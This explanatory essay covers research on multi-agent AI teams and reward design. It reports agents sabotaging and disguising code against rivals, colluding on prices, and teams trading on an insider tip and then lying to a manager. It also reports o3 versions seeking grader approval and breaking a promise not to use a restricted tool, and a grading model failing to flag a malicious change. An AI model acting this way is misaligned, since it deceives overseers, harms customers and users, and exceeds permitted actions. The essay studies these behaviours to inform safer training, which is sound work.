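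In another experiment, three agents were told to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and did not know about one another. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out, shut down one another's programs and disguised their own code as a rival's. Later models usually agreed to a truce. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in one, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Even a truce could involve some manipulation. One Mythos 5 agent proposed a contest to choose the language, favoured criteria on which its own language would probably win, and reminded itself not to be seen doing so.

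The two groups of agents faced different situations, so this contrast doesn't show that OpenAI trained its agents on shared reward and Anthropic did not. At OpenAI, one agent's discovery about the grader could help every stuck agent, while only one of Anthropic's three programmers could succeed. When Anthropic's agents had compatible goals, as in the search for security flaws, they cooperated too.

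Anthropic's pricing experiment shows most clearly how cooperation can harm outsiders. Between three and eight agents sold the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings. The sellers could coordinate honestly with one another at their customers' expense without having to lie to them. They coordinated without any shared reward because higher prices suited them all.

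Agents can also pass on a lie without meaning to. Anthropic had a listener agent make decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a set rate, and nobody warned the listener that a report might be false. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. If an honest but trusting agent wrote a team's final report, it could repeat a teammate's lie to the user.

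A common goal didn't guarantee good communication either. In a further test, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't, and together these private facts pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models only 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The agents had no reason to deceive one another, but they either didn't volunteer what they knew or didn't press the point once the others seemed to agree.

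### Teams that behave worse than single agents

In the incident, the few agents that declined to take part did not stop the others. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found a similar pattern in ordinary business tasks. They gave the same assignments to a single agent and to a team of agents that all ran the same model. In ten of the 12 tasks, the assignment was to write a consulting proposal for a situation in which a US regulator had taken action against a real company, for example over discriminatory lending. Language models graded each proposal for business value and how well it followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude.

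With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' work scored higher than single agents' work for business value but 2.92 points lower for ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused the assignment more often, and a refusal got full marks for ethics. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them also scored the single agents' proposals higher for ethics.

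Shen and colleagues trace the problem partly to the division of labour, because agents that worked on a narrow part of the task lost sight of the ethical limits on the overall task. Refusals also had little effect, because the other agents stopped emailing an agent that refused and carried on without it. As a result, the agent that wrote the final proposal seldom heard the objection. Adding simple reviews did not close the gap.

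The study measured ethics rather than honesty, but a divided team could mislead a user in the same way without any member lying. For example, a tester might tell a programmer that the payment system fails under heavy load, while a third agent, which never sees that message, tells the user in good faith that all known problems have been fixed.

Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, measured deception directly, in a simulated trading firm. A single agent, or a team of three, received a tip about a secret merger, on which it would be illegal to trade. The agent or team decided whether to trade, reported its reasons to a manager and then answered a direct question about what it had known. The experimenters tested seven open-weight models under 20 combinations of instructions and pressure, with 100 trials of each:

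| | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Of those that traded, hid the reason in the report | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Of those that hid it, kept hiding it when asked | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| All runs that ended in sustained deception | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Sustained deception was twice as common with teams as with single agents, but almost entirely because teams made the illegal trade more often. After that trade, a single agent was nearly as likely to lie as a team. The experiment's design may explain some of the difference in trading. One team member was assigned to gather and pass on both public and private market information, which could have made using the tip look like part of the team's normal work.

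The two studies show that tests of a single agent can fail to predict how a team of the same agents will behave. They don't show how training on a shared reward affects honesty, because neither study trained its teams that way.

### Could outsiders share the reward?

A defender of team reward can reply that these failures come from defining the team too narrowly. If the reward also counted effects on users and the public, misleading them would lower it. Suppose the sellers in the pricing experiment raise the price by 1 on ten sales. They gain 10 and their customers lose 10, so a reward that counted both equally would not change. If the higher price also drove away a customer who would have gained from buying at the old one, collusion would lower the reward.

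The weight that the reward gives to outsiders matters, as the team spirit weight did in OpenAI Five. Suppose a false report gains a team 8 points and loses its user 10. If the reward gives the user's loss half the weight of the team's gain, the false report still earns 3. The net gain disappears only when the weight reaches 0.8. The reward must also measure the loss accurately. A rating from a user who still believes the report records no loss, so a reward that includes that rating still leaves out the harm to the user.

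Developers also cannot include everyone's losses in the reward. Hugging Face had no part in the tasks that OpenAI set, so a reward based on the results for the user would have left out Hugging Face's losses. A general penalty for unauthorised actions could cover such cases, but a grader would have to detect those actions.

The grader should stay outside the rewarded group. If it shared the team's reward, it would gain by giving high scores, and developers would learn very little from its judgements. Even without a shared reward, a grader can identify too closely with the agents it checks. When METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to study the incident, the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule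 out that it had.

Developers can also train honesty towards outsiders directly, whatever reward the team shares. Onyame and colleagues fine-tuned their models on general examples of disclosing harmful instructions and admitting earlier dishonesty, none of which involved trading. Sustained deception by teams fell from 62% of runs to 30%, then to 15% after a further stage in which a smaller model trained for honesty guided each model's choice of words. Teams remained more deceptive than single agents, which ended at 6%.

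Much of the improvement came from better behaviour rather than more honest reports. After the first stage, teams traded on the tip in 37% of runs, down from 68%. But when they did trade, they still hid the reason to the end about 81% of the time, down from 91%. A company that relied on such agents to report their own misconduct would still miss most of it.

OpenAI plans to train its models to be more honest about their actions and harder to manipulate through unverified messages from other agents. In the July transcripts, some of the agents that considered reporting the attack saw no way to do so. A simpler addition would be for developers to give every agent a direct channel to a human and test whether agents use it when their teammates break the rules. The test should include teams that have done nothing wrong, as Rosu and Wang's training of auditors did.

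## Disputed point: does the unit of reward matter more than the grader?

Most of the proposals above assume that changing what a reward covers will change what a model learns to do. A sceptic can reply that a capable model may learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Such a model would confess when confessions earn points and lie when the grader can't detect the lie, whether each reward covered a sentence or a whole team's work.

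Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. This differs from reward hacking, since a model that has learned to skip difficult software tests is hacking even if it never considers the grader. A reward-seeker may do honest work because it expects the grader to catch dishonest work. In an example from their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training answered 4.

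As long as the grader rewards honesty, a reward-seeker and an honest model behave the same way. An experimenter can tell them apart only by changing what the model believes about the grader. Stating the new belief in the prompt works badly, because models often recognise the test. One model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

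Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the belief through training. They used several versions of o3 saved during a single run of reinforcement learning, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. For each version, the procedure was as follows:

1. Invent two worlds. In one, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code with double quotation marks, while users prefer single ones. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
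2. Have a language model write thousands of documents set in each world, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. These describe what the grader and the users prefer but not how AI models behave, so the model can't simply imitate what it reads.
3. Train one copy of the model on the documents from each world.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses double quotation marks.

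If R is the rate of double quotation marks, the measure is

gap = R(grader wants double, users want single) − R(grader wants single, users want double)

A model that always follows the grader scores 1, one that always follows the users scores −1, and one that ignores both scores 0. For the main comparisons, the experimenters converted the rates to log-odds so that they could still detect a change in a style the model already used almost always or almost never.

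The documents had to give the two parties opposing preferences. In an earlier attempt, they described only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership agreed with EU law, and adopted the style.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model's gaps favoured the party it had learned to please. They also tested a model that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

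With o3, they tested three harmless coding styles on 14 sets of programming tasks. The average gap in the grader's favour grew from early to late versions, though the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. Gaps between other pairs of parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

### When honesty depends on the grader

The experimenters then replaced coding style with honesty. In one world, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it could not complete the task without that tool. The figures show how often it broke the promise, in about 300 attempts per condition:

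| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it read any documents, the late version broke its promise close to 87% of the time. The larger change therefore came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty, which made the model keep most of its promises even though OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents also made honesty more prominent in general. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

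This is strong evidence that the late version's honesty depended on what it thought the grader rewarded. It doesn't show that the unit of reward is unimportant, because the experiment compared different amounts of training without varying the unit. The experiment also covered only one training run, and the versions tested had none of the safety training that normally precedes a release.

People also disagree about what o3 was pursuing. In the discussion of *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, one commenter doubts that o3 would tamper with the reward mechanism itself if it could, and thinks it wanted to "solve the task" only in certain kinds of programming. This view could explain why the late version usually broke its promise, but not why documents about the grader cut the rate to 9%.

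According to a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, many people who saw o3's reasoning called it "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and so worried less. They were assuming that the unit of reward still matters. A model that cares only about the reward for its current episode has no reason to accept a lower score now to influence a later one. If models learn to seek reward over whatever the training program counts as one episode, a developer could limit how far ahead they scheme by keeping episodes short.

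### A replication that found no effect

In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, but the effect did not appear. Ai2 publishes versions of Olmo from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the results, so outsiders can compare them.

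Several differences could explain the disagreement:

- Olmo 3 comes in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters, according to the model card for Ai2's *Olmo 3.1 7B RL-Zero Math*, while OpenAI has not published o3's size. Højmark and colleagues expect more capable models to have clearer concepts of the grader, the user and the developer, and the method relies on those concepts.
- The o3 run may have involved much more reinforcement learning. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares two 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo that differ only in about three extra weeks of RLVR. The version with more training mentioned that it was being tested about twice as often. Awareness of a test is not reward-seeking, but a model that never thinks about graders can't seek their approval by reasoning about them.
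- Before RLVR, Olmo 3 goes through a stage that trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. The same analysis found that this stage sharply reduced remarks about being tested. The o3 versions may have started from a different point.
- Training may have given o3 more opportunities to gain from studying its grader. If a grader is hard to fool and the task is clear, thinking about the grader adds little to a model's score.
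- A model can fail to respond because it doesn't care what the grader wants, or because the documents didn't change its beliefs. Even in Højmark and colleagues' own experiments, models seldom recalled the new facts in some settings.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model became misaligned in training that taught it to hack its rewards, so the difference in opportunities to hack is worth testing first. Researchers could train one copy of Olmo 3 with a grader that is easy to fool and another with a reliable one, keep everything else the same, and measure the gap in both. vigji has published the code and documents they would need.

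### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The two models may also differ in how varied their training tasks were. One argument is that more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. Apollo Research and collaborators at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed Trait Selection Decomposition to let researchers test arguments about training pressures with measurements, and verified it across different reinforcement-learning pipelines.

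The variety of tasks might matter because it affects which strategies a model gets enough practice to learn. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 attempts, split evenly across tasks, and the model needs 1,000 attempts to learn any one strategy. With five tasks, each gets 2,000 attempts, so the model can learn a separate trick for every task. With 100 tasks, each gets only 100 attempts, which is too few to learn a trick specific to that task. But the model can still learn to work out what the grader will check, because it can practise that in all 10,000 attempts.

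*Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, examines the same idea with a toy model. Each attempt either involves reasoning about the grader or uses a local skill that suits the particular task. Let p be the share of attempts that involve reasoning about the grader, S their success rate, and L the success rate of the others. The toy model resembles the replicator equation, in which p changes in proportion to

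p(1 − p)(S − L)

Suppose S is 60% and L is 40%. Reasoning about the grader then becomes more common, but about 25 times more slowly when p is 1% than when p is 50%. When p is 1%, the local skill also gets 99% of the practice. In a single task, L will often catch up with S before p has grown much, and p then stops growing.

More tasks can change the outcome because learning transfers between them. Each time reasoning about the grader earns more reward in one task, the model becomes more likely to try it in the others. In the essay's simulations, adding varied tasks increased reward-seeking, provided that reward-seeking gave an advantage on average at the start and transferred at least as well as the local skills did. The rarer reward-seeking was at first, the more varied the tasks had to be for it to take over. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplied the required variety by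 roughly the same factor.

These results assume that both approaches can eventually reach the same success rate, that practice at one doesn't improve the other, and that the model trains on all the tasks in parallel until learning stops. These are strong assumptions, and the essay calls some of them unrealistic. One commenter objects that learning to reason about graders should take effort. If a reward-seeker still needs the local skill to do the task, training might do better to improve that skill directly.

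Researchers have so far tested forecasts of this kind in actual training only in small ways. Soubki and colleagues tracked internal features of a two-billion-parameter model and found that a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether that feature then rose or fell. The size and path of the change varied between features.

Varied training should also favour good strategies, such as reading the instructions carefully and checking one's work, because they help with almost every task. Redwood Research says it is far from certain that training will produce reward-seekers or models with similar motives, partly because techniques such as inoculation prompting can help well-intentioned models score almost as well.

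If the grader makes no mistakes, doing what the user wants and doing what the grader rewards get the same score, so the reward can't separate them. The model's starting habits then strongly affect which one is reinforced more. If the model follows the user's wishes in 30% of attempts and pursues what the grader rewards in 10%, with the same advantage, the first habit gets three times as much total reinforcement. When the grader makes mistakes the model can predict, pursuing what the grader rewards scores higher.

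Task variety therefore complicates the sceptic's case against the importance of the unit. Each reward may still cover one answer, but adding tasks widens the unit that training selects over, because a way of thinking has to succeed across all of them. If the argument about variety is right, changing that unit can make reward-seeking more or less likely, even if the graders are no easier to fool.

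### Changing the unit while the grader stays the same

People who think the unit matters can cite experiments that held the scoring constant. The evolved robots sent useful or misleading signals depending on which robots the experimenters grouped and selected together. In Farquhar and colleagues' programming experiment, crediting each step separately stopped a model from writing easy tests for its own code, even with the same rewards. Park's language-model teams also behaved differently under different credit rules, but an error in the formula probably explains much of that result.

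The unit had a smaller effect in Li and colleagues' experiment, where adding a checker helped far more than moving from whole-answer to token-level credit. This can't settle which matters more in general, because the change of unit came second and had much less room for improvement.

Whether the unit of reward or the grader matters more depends on who receives the false message. If a lie takes more points from a teammate than it gives the liar, switching from individual to team reward means that lying lowers the liar's reward, even with the same grader. If the agent instead lies to the grader and adds 4 points to the team's score, the lie earns 4 points when the reward goes to the team and still earns something when the agent receives only a share. Changing how the team divides its reward can't remove the incentive for this lie, but a grader that detects it can.

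The same reasoning applies to a reward-seeker. Under team reward, it would tell its teammates the truth whenever that raised the team's score, so the sceptic goes too far in claiming that the unit makes no difference to such a model. But the model's beliefs about the unit would also matter. A model trained on team reward might start misleading its teammates if it came to believe that the grader now scored each agent separately.

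Højmark and colleagues' method could test this. Experimenters could teach one copy of a model that the grader scores the team's total, and another that it scores each agent alone. They could then give both copies a chance to gain by misleading a teammate. If the two copies were equally honest, the model's honesty towards teammates would not depend on its beliefs about the unit of reward.

### Rewarding honesty directly

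Developers can also change what the grader rewards while keeping the same unit. In June 2026, OpenAI reported adding a small amount of training on beneficial traits to a realistic reinforcement learning run. The traits included honesty, admitting uncertainty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The training used realistic conversations about subjects such as health, education, science and law that put each trait under pressure. The resulting model did better than a comparison model trained with the same amount of computing on over 80% of more than 50 measures of alignment and beneficial behaviour.

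Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the core of this work with open models and their own data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps of GRPO, sampling 16 answers to each of 32 prompts per step. The model improved in subjects that its beneficial-trait training did not cover, and it became harder to corrupt with prompts that assigned it a harmful persona. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

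The spread to new subjects is encouraging, because a grader can't cover every situation in which a model might lie. But a reward-seeking model could show the same improvement. Training might teach it that graders reward honesty in law as well as in medicine, and it would then behave well on any test that seemed to have a grader.

The broken-promise test could help separate these explanations. Researchers could take versions of a model from before and after training on beneficial traits, then use documents to teach both that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means. If the training had made the model value honesty for its own sake, the trained version should still break its promise less often than the untrained one. If the training had only changed the model's beliefs about graders, the documents should undo most of the improvement.
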